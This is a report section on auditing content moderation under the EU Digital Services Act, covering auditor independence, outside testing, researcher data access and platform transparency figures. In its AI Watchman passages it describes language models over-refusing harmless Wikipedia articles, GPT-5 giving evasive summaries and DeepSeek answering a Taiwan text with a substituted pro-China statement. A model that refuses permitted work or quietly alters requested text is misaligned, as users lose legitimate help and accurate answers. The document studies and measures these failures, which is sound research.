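In the first round, FTI Consulting audited X's obligations to manage systemic risks, even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over those obligations. FTI was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on them.

FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data. X told FTI that it had assessed its data-related risks separately, but didn't produce the document. FTI also criticised how X had assessed its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving those posts up could cause harm.

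X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round of audits, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO reached no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

Zornetta counted nine negative conclusions in FTI's audit of X. In the second round, according to KPMG, X had none, though its overall audit opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations. Some of the fall in negative conclusions across platforms therefore came from X, which had changed its auditor after refusing to act on several of FTI's findings.

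Albert argues that X replaced its auditor with one it could expect to withhold judgement. The sequence of events fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The DSA doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and other EU audit rules force companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence. FTI's judgement was also open to question. Zornetta notes that FTI found X had complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data, while the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view.

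Whatever X's motives, the case shows a gap in the rules on independence. They forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but they let a platform hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor that hopes to keep a client for the full ten years could therefore lose nine more years of fees if its first report displeases the platform.

This pressure doesn't always stop auditors from criticising platforms. The large accounting firms have issued many negative conclusions, and Pornhub's auditor criticised it two years in a row. But the negative conclusions have mostly concerned notices, deadlines and missing information, where the law is fairly clear and mistakes are easy to demonstrate. The pressure is probably stronger where auditors must use their own judgement, as with systemic risks.

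Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and state-funded auditing bodies as alternatives. If a public body assigned auditors to platforms, an auditor that criticised a platform would have less reason to fear losing its next contract. There might still be few firms to choose from. Zornetta points out that few organisations combine knowledge of risk management, technology and social harm, and that the independence rules exclude some of those that do.

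### How long a fault can go unnoticed

Even a thorough yearly audit would detect many faults late. Suppose a platform's error rate jumps on a random day and stays high until an auditor checks. If checks take place every T months, the fault waits T/2 months for the next one on average. With r months between the check and publication, the public learns of the fault after an average of

T/2 + r

The first audits of the main social media platforms covered August 2023 to June 2024, and the reports came out around the end of November, about five months later. If auditors check only at the end of a year-long audit period, a problem that arises during the year becomes public after 11 months on average (six until the check and five until publication), and after 17 months at most. The platform learns of it sooner, because auditors finished most of those first reports by early September.

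More frequent audits would shorten the wait, but only up to a point:

| Time between checks | Average wait for a check | Time to publication | Average total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 5 months | 6.5 months |
| 1 month | 0.5 months | 5 months | 5.5 months |
| 1 month | 0.5 months | 1 month | 1.5 months |

Moving from yearly to monthly checks halves the delay. Most of the remaining delay is reporting time, so monthly audits would also need much shorter reports, perhaps a few error rates with their margins of error. By comparison, the platform's own weekly test in the earlier example detected a large jump in errors in about three weeks.

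The calculation assumes that the fault lasts until the check and that the auditor finds it. A two-week fault has about a 4% chance of being present on any particular day of the year. An auditor can also look back through the platform's records, but if it spreads 25 items evenly over the year, only about one will come from those two weeks, which is too few to show that the error rate doubled. A yearly auditor also couldn't have helped users during a short fault like Meta's bug in late 2025.

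By the time an audit report is published, the platform may have replaced the system it describes. A platform that retrains its classifier every 13 weeks will have replaced it at least once between the end of the audit period and publication. The auditor's findings about complaints and record-keeping may still hold, because those procedures change more slowly. An error rate for the old classifier would be useful mainly as a baseline.

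This is the case for adding continuous audits of a few error rates and leaving the full legal review to the annual audit. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates repeated audits, and its results support unannounced timing and minimum sample sizes.

Article 37 requires an audit "at least" once a year, so a platform could already commission more. But it would have to pay for the extra audits, and they might reveal faults that a yearly audit would miss.

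## How outsiders test live systems

Auditors depend on a platform's cooperation and usually publish once a year. Researchers, journalists and campaigners can test a live service without that cooperation, at any time and as often as their resources allow. Their three main methods differ in what the testers know for certain.

| Method | What the testers know | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
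| Send the same texts to a moderation service again and again | The texts haven't changed | Whether the service's answers have changed |
| Run simulated user accounts | Everything each account has done | Whether the platform treats accounts differently when they differ in one respect |
| Report illegal posts and follow each report | The platform knew about the post | Whether it removed the post, and how quickly |

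### The same 3,121 texts every two weeks

Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services only once, so their audit couldn't detect later changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that automatically repeats this kind of test and publishes the results on a website.

The researchers started with 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 English Wikipedia articles on these 421 social issues, kept a fixed version of each, and translated them all into Chinese. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal is more likely to be caused by the subject than by the wording.

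Every two weeks, AI Watchman prompts language models to repeat each article and counts the refusals. In 2025 it tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in both languages. Every week, it also sends the articles to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that flags content in categories such as violence and self-harm. The table shows the share of articles that each system refused or flagged.

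| System | All articles | Articles on sensitive topics in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

Most of these refusals look like over-blocking, at least outside China, where the law restricts what chatbots may produce. For example, the moderation endpoint flagged an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Because the articles are harmless, the test can't measure how much harmful text the systems let through.

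Some refusals may be unrelated to the article's subject. The stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals was the article's length, even though the researchers had tried again with a shorter version. Dai and colleagues doubt this explanation because the model repeated many longer articles.

The count also misses evasive answers. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it replied with one calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 often offers a summary or leaves out passages. AI Watchman detects refusals by error codes and set phrases such as "I can't repeat", so part of GPT-5's low refusal rate may come from replies that avoid those phrases.

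### Two unannounced shifts

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% a week later. GPT-5's refusals referred to "detailed medical instructions or dosages", among other things. OpenAI had announced no change on either subject.

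These percentages represent very few articles. GPT-5 had refused two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Each topic has at most ten articles, so the rise for Israel was at most four articles.

A language model can also answer the same request differently each time. To rule out chance, Dai and colleagues sent four articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Article | Result in the regular test | Refusals in 100 repeats |
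|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Refused | 88, and 12 evasive answers |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

The repeats make chance an unlikely explanation for the rise. If GPT-4.1 had always refused "Abortion" 88% of the time, the article would have had a 12% chance of avoiding refusal in one earlier round and a 1.4% chance of avoiding it in two. But a single query can be misleading, since the regular test had recorded no refusal of "Anti-abortion movements", which the model refused three times out of four.

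The cause is much less certain. On 3 September, Texas lawmakers passed a bill that lets private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication, and Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been reacting to the debate over it. GPT-5's new refusals date from 2 September, the day before the vote, but the bill was already in the news. A routine update or a safety measure aimed at drug dosages could also have caused the refusals, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

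Coincidences are also easy to find in a test this large. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, checking 421 topics every two weeks would produce about 550 false alarms a year for every model, many of them close in time to a relevant news story. AI Watchman is therefore most useful for finding possible changes, which researchers can check with repeated queries.

AI Watchman tests language models and a moderation service, not a social network. A platform that moderates with GPT-5 would ask it to judge a post against a written policy, which is a different task from repeating an encyclopaedia article. The results still matter to platforms that rent their models, because they show that a model's behaviour can change within two weeks without an announcement.

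### Simulated accounts

Outsiders usually can't send text directly to a social network's classifier, but they can set up accounts that behave like users and record how the platform responds.

For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 such accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account spent a day searching for videos on its assigned subject, such as vaccination or US politics, and watching those that matched its assigned opinion. It then scrolled through TikTok's recommendations for 9 or 15 days. A language model used each video's description and audio transcript to decide whether the account should watch and like the video or skip it. The model identified the subject correctly at least 95% of the time on 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand.

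The accounts came across more than 80,000 different videos. TikTok tended to steer accounts interested in vaccines or climate change towards neutral subjects, but it kept showing political videos to those interested in US politics. Over time it favoured videos opposed to right-wing politics, whereas several earlier studies had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning ones.

The method's main strength is that researchers can compare accounts that differ in only one respect. They also know each account's full history, so they can catch false explanations of why the platform chose a video. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

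Pecher and colleagues tested recommendations rather than removals. To test moderation, the accounts would also have to publish posts. Researchers could, for example, post the same harmless warning about contaminated pills in German and in Maltese, then use other accounts to check whether each post was still visible. This could reveal removals and a loss of reach. Testing for missed violations this way is much harder, because researchers would have to publish hate speech or drug advertisements themselves, which could harm real users and break the law.

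Simulated accounts also aren't typical users. All 68 accounts in the TikTok study posed as people aged 18 to 24, connected through US servers and liked every video that suited their assigned interests. According to Solarova and colleagues, choices such as account settings and session length can change an audit's conclusions. TikTok banned none of the accounts, but that doesn't prove it treated them like real users.

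### Reporting illegal posts

Testers can avoid publishing harmful posts by reporting ones that are already online. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse and campaigns for stricter enforcement of the DSA, did this between April 2024 and July 2025. HateAid's *Rights without reach* describes 301 reports to five platforms about content such as incitement to hatred, banned symbols and insults. Lawyers checked each item first, and HateAid reported only those very likely to be illegal. It then filed 134 complaints with the platforms and took 50 cases to independent dispute bodies.

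Platforms removed 44% of the content after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. After all the complaints and disputes, they had removed 57%. Results varied widely by platform:

| Platform | Removed after a report, 2024 | Removed after a report, 2025 | Successful complaints, 2024 | Successful complaints, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 65% | 41% | 37.5% | 6% |
| Instagram | 29% | 40% | 33% | 0% |
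| TikTok | 26% | 46% | 19% | 0% |
| X | About 67% | About 67% | 18% | 21% |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% | No procedure for comments | No procedure for comments |

HateAid connects the decline at Meta with the company's rule changes of January 2025. Those changes should not have affected illegal content, which Meta must deal with regardless of its own rules. On Facebook, removals after a report or complaint fell from 78% to 44%. On Instagram, they fell from 52% to 40%. The Instagram decline was entirely due to complaints no longer succeeding, as a larger share of initial reports led to removal than before.

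These figures are rough. The 301 reports were spread over five platforms and two years, so each percentage for removals after a report is based on about 30 reports on average and has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. HateAid also reported different posts each year and acknowledges that its results are not representative. The fall in Facebook's total is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but a different mix of posts could explain part of it.

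HateAid also has an interest in finding failures because it is a campaigning organisation, and it chose the posts itself. The dispute bodies provide some check on its legal judgement. They decided 25 of the 50 cases. In 20 of these they confirmed that the content was illegal, in one they rejected the request, and in the other four the platform had already removed the content. Most of the undecided cases were with two bodies, one in Malta that decided none of its 11 cases and one in Austria that decided one of its 14.

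Testers who report only illegal posts can measure only how often a platform fails to remove them. A platform that deleted everything users reported would score 100%, so X's high removal rate doesn't show that its decisions were more accurate than YouTube's. To compare accuracy, testers could also report lawful posts that resemble the illegal ones, such as a news article that quotes a threat, and count how many the platform wrongly removes. They would have to do this sparingly and arrange for those posts to be restored, because each mistake would take down a real user's lawful post.

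The timing of replies gave HateAid some evidence of how the platforms reached their decisions. Of the reports TikTok processed in 2024, it answered 62% after exactly 30 minutes. This suggests automation, but TikTok never labelled a decision as automated. TikTok has said that software first checks such reports against the platform's own rules, and that a person considers the law only if the software finds no violation. X decided 70% of reports in less than an hour, although it says people review them all.

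Coded language was a particular weakness. In 2024, TikTok gave no decision for at least three months on 71% of the reports about illegal comments that used emoji or unusual characters to evade filters.

HateAid also found that reporting a threat on Facebook as a violation of the company's rules took 5 clicks, but reporting it as illegal took at least 15. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* describes long, burdensome forms that discourage people from reporting illegal content. YouTube never sent a decision on 48% of HateAid's reports in 2024 and 34% in 2025, which fits the auditors' findings about missing notices.

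### Access to platforms' data

None of these methods can measure recall across a whole platform. HateAid found that YouTube left up about two-thirds of the content HateAid reported, but outsiders can't tell from this how many illegal comments YouTube hosts or what share its systems catch. Measuring this would take a random sample of all posts, including removed ones, which only the platform can provide.

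Platforms used to share some data voluntarily, but several later stopped. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that X withdrew free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024. Some researchers instead collected data without permission, for example by using software to copy public pages. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) describes such independent research as being in a legal grey zone.

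Article 40 of the DSA now gives researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against those risks, which include content moderation.

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Posts by politicians | Which posts users saw in their feeds |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland |
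| Typical wait | Weeks to months | Probably several months |
| Results | Platforms accept many applications and reject many others | Regulators had approved none by mid-September 2026 |

The acceptance rate for applications to access public data rose from 34% in the second half of 2024 to 76% in the first half of 2025 at TikTok, and from 33% to 61% at YouTube. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) reports these figures and average waiting times of 69 days at X, 32 at TikTok and 13 at YouTube. The waiting times are based on only 33 applications that researchers chose to report, three of them to YouTube, so they are a weak basis for comparing the platforms.

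Applications for non-public data have stricter conditions. Under *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also protect the data, show that they need it and publish their results free of charge. A newspaper or campaign group would therefore usually need a university or research institute as a partner. Applicants don't have to be based in the EU.

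Once the regulator accepts a data request, the platform can't simply refuse it. The platform can ask for changes, but it must propose an alternative if it can't provide the data. Platforms must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, though Klinger and colleagues found that only a few contain meaningful information. Researchers often have to describe data they have never seen precisely and justify their request for it.

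In September 2025, Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) looked at what researchers planned to request. A year later, none had received approval for non-public data, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), which summarises a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. Regulators were going through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval, and a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.

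Platforms objected to the access rules, arguing that their data was highly sensitive and researchers might mishandle it. Bruns notes that the same platforms regularly sell such data. The privacy concern is still reasonable, especially for moderation research. Even public posts can reveal someone's religion or sexuality, and removed posts may include home addresses or intimate images. Researchers could reduce the risk by labelling a sample inside a secure system and exporting only the error rates.

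### The fine on X

In December 2025, two years after opening proceedings, the European Commission fined X €120 million. Peers notes that this was the Commission's first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Klinger and colleagues link the fine partly to X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The decision also concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its database of advertisements. X's owner, Elon Musk, responded by calling for the EU to be abolished.

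Researchers who had applied for the data and waited were better placed to notice the problem than readers of FTI Consulting's audit, which had found X compliant on this point.

The fine shows that the Commission will enforce the right to public data, but a researcher studying an election can't wait two years for a decision. In the UK, an expert taskforce concluded this September that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

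### What a standing test would need

A group that wanted to test moderation continuously would need a fixed core of texts to detect changes in the system. But results can also change because those texts get older. Some of GPT-4.1's refusals in the AI Watchman test mentioned events after the model's training data ended. A newer model would know about those events and might refuse fewer of the same articles, even if the company's policy hadn't changed.

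The test therefore also needs a part that testers refresh, perhaps monthly, with new posts that native speakers have labelled under the current rules. If testers run each batch when it is new and again a month later, they can separate changes in the system from changes in the posts, just as a platform can by rerunning its own fixed test set.

AI Watchman's articles are public, so other researchers can check the work, but a company could also train its model to handle those particular articles. People who run an ongoing test should keep some of its articles secret until after they have used them.

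Auditors need to test each local language separately, because a model can treat the same subject differently in each. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek about Taiwan in February 2025, it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but answered in Russian. Their team included a native Chinese speaker, who could check the translations and recognise evasive replies. Testing each additional language would require someone with the same skills in that language.

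The computing costs are modest. Dai and colleagues estimate that running their test weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in model fees. Repeating every query to measure random variation could multiply that by a hundred, but testers can limit the repeats to queries whose results have changed. At the prices the researchers paid for GPT-5, sending 50 such articles 20 times each would cost about $50 to $70.

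Staff time is harder to fund. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. They also left the check for evasive answers out of the regular test because reading hundreds of replies took too long. HateAid needed lawyers to check every post. A foundation paid for its project, but the test phase ended in August 2025, so its figures can't show whether Facebook's removal rate has since recovered.

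Testers who also want non-public data under Article 40 must secure funding before they apply for the data, but before funders commit any money, they usually want to know that researchers will get the data.

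## What platforms disclose and what is missing

Until researchers can get non-public data, people outside a platform have to rely mainly on two disclosures that the DSA requires. Transparency reports give totals for a period, and the public database of statements of reasons covers individual decisions.

| | Transparency report | Database of statements of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Totals for six months | One entry per decision |
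| Timing | Twice a year for very large platforms | "Without undue delay" after each decision |
| Main fields | Government orders, user notices, the platform's own moderation, complaints and disputes, automated tools and their accuracy, moderators, monthly users by country | Type of restriction, legal or contractual ground, category of violation, type of content, dates, what prompted the decision, use of automation |
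| Left out | Individual decisions | The post itself, the user, and every post the platform left up |

Early transparency reports were hard to compare because each platform chose its own measures. Instagram published an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok published an accuracy of 98.6% and an error rate of 1.4% (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, *From Reports to Reality*, 2025). The European Commission introduced common templates to make reports easier to compare (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835*, 2024). Platforms first used them in reports on the second half of 2025, published in early 2026. Very large platforms must now report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, overall and for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

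### Which changes would show

Neither disclosure has a field for a model's version, threshold or prompt wording. Readers have to infer changes to these from their effects, and most effects have more than one possible cause.

| Change to the system | What outsiders might see | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The platform raises a threshold | Fewer removals in one category | Fewer violations |
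| A language model replaces human reviewers | More decisions marked as automated, fewer moderators | A new definition of "automated" |
| Staff rewrite a rule | Removals move from one category to another | Staff rename or merge categories |
| A retrained classifier gets worse in one language | Lower accuracy for that language in the next report | Different labellers or a different sample |
| A new model removes different posts but just as many | Possibly nothing | |

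The platform in the earlier example acts on 4,400 of every million posts. Suppose that number falls to 3,100. The platform may have raised its threshold, so that it now removes only 100 harmless posts but misses 2,000 violations instead of 1,000. Or a group of drug sellers may have left, so that only 3,375 posts break the rules. An unchanged system would then catch 2,700 of those, miss 675 and remove about 400 harmless posts. The database would show 3,100 removals in both cases, although users would see about three times as many violations in the first.

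Precision is 97% in the first case and 87% in the second, so it would distinguish them. But the transparency report averages precision over six months and many kinds of violation. If the share of wrongful removals doubled from 9% to 18% for two weeks, the six-month average would rise only to about 9.7%.

Staffing figures are easier to interpret. Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) compares TikTok's reports and finds that the number of TikTok's moderators for the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026. Outsiders could discover this change in the moderation system without access to the company, but the figures don't show how it affected decisions.

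Platforms often leave the most informative optional fields of the database empty. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reports that platforms rarely filled in the field that links a decision to the rule behind it and largely omitted the explanation of why content was illegal. Without those fields, an outsider can't easily tell whether a platform has started to apply an existing rule to new kinds of posts.

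### Checking one disclosure against the other

Researchers can compare the two disclosures because both describe the same decisions. An early study by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci used 195 million database entries from September 2023 to January 2024. As Tessa and colleagues summarise it, Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but marked no decision in the database as fully automated. X reported some automation in one of the two disclosures and none in the other.

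Some of the oddities in that study had innocent causes. Snapchat recorded notices from "trusted flaggers" before anyone in the EU held that legal status, apparently because it ran its own programme with the same name. The database also had no field for actions against accounts rather than posts, so platforms had to file these under "other".

Sekwenz and colleagues looked more closely at Instagram. They compared the number of accounts it reported terminating with the number in the database:

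| Instagram's report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.5 million | 0.1 million |
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

The first gap probably exists because the database opened only on 26 September 2023. The later gaps are harder to explain, especially since the database went from having too few entries to having too many. Instagram wrote of "terminations" in one place and "restrictions" in the other, so it may have been counting different things. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Instagram also acknowledged in its 2024 risk assessment that it generated some database entries afterwards from logs.

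The categories in Instagram's reports changed as well. In the first report, the listed categories add up to 4.9 million removals, but the stated total is 76.3 million. The total included "other violations", and the second report added a spam category with 29.6 million removals, so much of the missing 71.4 million may have been spam. Total removals fell by 67% between the second and third reports. Spam accounts for 98% of that fall, while all other removals dropped only from about 7.4 million to 6.9 million. A reader who saw only the total might have concluded that Instagram had largely stopped moderating, and even the breakdown doesn't show whether there was less spam or Instagram had become more lenient about it.

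### Do the new templates help?

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, repeated the comparison for the first reports that used the common templates. They collected all 630 million statements of reasons that eight large social media platforms filed between July and December 2025. The next table shows how many times each platform acted on its own initiative against breaches of its terms, according to each source.

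| Platform | Database | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
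| X | None | 20.9 million |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the counts in the platform's report and in the database differ by about 10% or less, which is reasonable for two systems that count separately. A gap doesn't prove that a platform hid anything, because the DSA doesn't require a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam. A platform that removes a lot of spam should therefore have more actions in its report than in the database, which may explain part of the difference at YouTube and LinkedIn.

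X filed no statements for own-initiative decisions. Its roughly 220,000 statements all concerned illegal content, nearly all of it supposedly synthetic media. X reported making practically all of these decisions without automation and on the day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Yet X's transparency report was among the best of the eight. Trujillo and colleagues suggest as an explanation that separate teams prepare the statements and the report.

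Snapchat has the opposite problem with notices about illegal content. In the database, it attributed about 1.76 million actions to such notices, but in its report it attributed only 2,961. It may have recorded ordinary user complaints as notices about illegal content in the database, but the figures alone can't confirm this.

The database is also less current than it is supposed to be. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* describes it as letting people follow decisions "almost in real time". LinkedIn and Snapchat came close, usually filing on the day of the decision. But TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and its median delay was 17.6 days. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the period was 30.9 days. Late entries still carry the date of the decision, so researchers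 can reconstruct what happened, but they can't use the database as an early warning for TikTok or X.

Even basic figures that platforms disclose can be wrong. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google, which owns YouTube, blamed a lack of precise guidance and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices. Researchers who used that figure to compare countries would greatly underestimate removals per user in the Netherlands.

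The Commission and platforms discussed inconsistencies between the two disclosures on 2 December 2026, and the platforms said they were willing to publish the most accurate data possible. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, above all of what counts as automated, and software that rejects badly completed reports before publication. The software would catch a missing language or a total that doesn't add up, but not a false number in the right box. Tessa and colleagues therefore also propose that regulators or vetted researchers reconstruct statements of reasons from the platform's own data and compare them with the ones it filed. Agreement between two reports by the same company shows only that the company is consistent.

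### The first comparable error rates

The templates have produced something new, namely precision and recall for the largest platforms in one format. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures for automated moderation:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
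| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone. That makes it nearly useless here. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall makes about 500 mistakes per million posts. Its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%, although it misses almost half of the violations.

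Facebook's lower recall doesn't establish that X moderates far better, because Facebook may have searched harder for violations its system had missed. Taken literally, YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that automation misses nearly every violation in user content, so YouTube may well have defined recall differently. For Instagram, the EU report gives a precision of 97%, while Meta's worldwide figure for the third quarter of 2025 was "more than 87%". The two figures cover different regions and perhaps different kinds of decision, but a gap of up to ten points is large enough to need an explanation.

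The breakdown by language, which could reveal failures that averages hide, is mostly missing. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, but a figure for Belgium, for example, mixes Dutch, French and German. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts.

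### TikTok's 112 million removals

Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU between July and December 2025. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and TikTok said that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The files it submitted under the DSA contain the same precision. If that figure applies to all the automated removals, then

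112 million × 0.938 ≈ 105 million automated removals

105 million × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million wrongful removals

That is nearly 14,000 a day. The true number could be higher if "confirmed" means only that nobody successfully appealed, or lower if the figure also covers milder measures on which the system makes more mistakes. Worldwide, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and later reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That rate is twice the EU error rate, but it covers only videos and includes decisions made by people.

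These numbers don't determine recall, which also depends on how many violations the automated systems missed. About 102.5 million automated removals were correct, so recall was 95% if the systems missed 5 million violations and 51% if they missed 100 million.

TikTok filed a recall figure of 93.8%, which is identical to the share of violating content that automation handled. Its other figures suggest that this is not a coincidence. For every 1,000 violations, a system with TikTok's precision and recall catches 938, misses 62 and wrongly removes about 23 harmless posts. Its accuracy matches the 91.8% that TikTok filed only if the calculation includes about 14 harmless posts that the system correctly left up. The live platform would have roughly 200,000 such posts for every 1,000 violations, since TikTok removes only about 0.5% of uploaded videos. TikTok therefore probably calculated recall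 from content that it had already found to break the rules, and counted a violation as missed only when a person had to deal with it. Under that definition, violations that neither the software nor a person detected don't lower recall.

Comparing TikTok's reports over time is no easier:

| Period | Removals in the EU | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | About 18 million (proactive only) | 99.1% accuracy |
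| First half of 2025 | About 27.8 million | 99.2% accuracy |
| Second half of 2025 | About 112 million | 97.6% precision |
| First half of 2026 | About 104 million | |

TikTok published the figures in the first row (TikTok, 2025) six months before those in the second. If 0.8% of the removals in early 2025 were mistakes, about 220,000 removals were wrongful, so wrongful removals seem to have increased more than tenfold within months. But the later total includes comments for the first time, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* points out, and TikTok had also changed its measure. Comments may be harder to moderate than videos because they are short and depend on context. Outsiders can't tell whether the system got worse or didn't change at all, because TikTok didn't publish the new figures without comments or the old measure alongside the new one.

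### X's published code

A platform could disclose the system itself. X has published much of the code that selects and ranks posts for its users' feeds, including filters that remove some posts. When it first did so, in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, said anyone would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the September 2025 version of this code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the data and models behind it. In 13 places, they could trace no further because X had not released the next component. For example, four filters can remove posts that the language model Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent. The code shows how the filters use those labels, but not the prompts, the definition of spam, or whether X has switched the filters on. X also left out the actual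 values of the 30 weights that determine how posts rank, which are all set to zero in the published code.

The code is also a snapshot. Musk said in March 2023 that X would update its algorithm "every 24 to 48 hours". Since the first release, the public repository has received only two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. On Musk's schedule, X would have changed the live system roughly 400 to 800 times between those updates, but nobody outside X knows whether it did. X published a separate, rewritten repository in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse.

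An outdated code release can mislead readers as well as leave things out. X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying, "verified" authors by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those boosts had been removed or were in code that no longer ran, though the ranking model still received an author's verification status. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in such abandoned code. A reader who didn't check which parts were still in use could have accused X of applying the boosts after it had stopped. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that X mark the parts in use, publish the production settings and keep the release up to date with the live system.

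Even a complete and current copy of a moderation system's code would not show how often the system is wrong. A dated list of changes with their measured effects would be more useful for oversight, and much shorter.

### What a change log would contain

The next table gives an invented example of what such a log might record when the platform that removes drug sales updates its classifier.

| Field | Example entry | Use |
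|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 March for 5% of posts, 6 March for all | Compare the database before and after |
| Component | Classifier, version 41 to 42; thresholds unchanged | Separate a new model from a new rule, prompt or threshold |
| Reason | Sellers had adopted a new emoji | Judge whether the result matches the aim |
| Languages affected | All 24; tested in 9 | See where nobody has checked |
| Error rates before and after | Recall 80% to 84%, precision 91% to 90%; in Portuguese, precision 90% to 78% | Find out who bears the cost of an improvement |
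| Rollback | Portuguese restored to version 41 on 10 March; 1,900 removals reviewed, 610 reversed | Check that the platform also corrected the harm |

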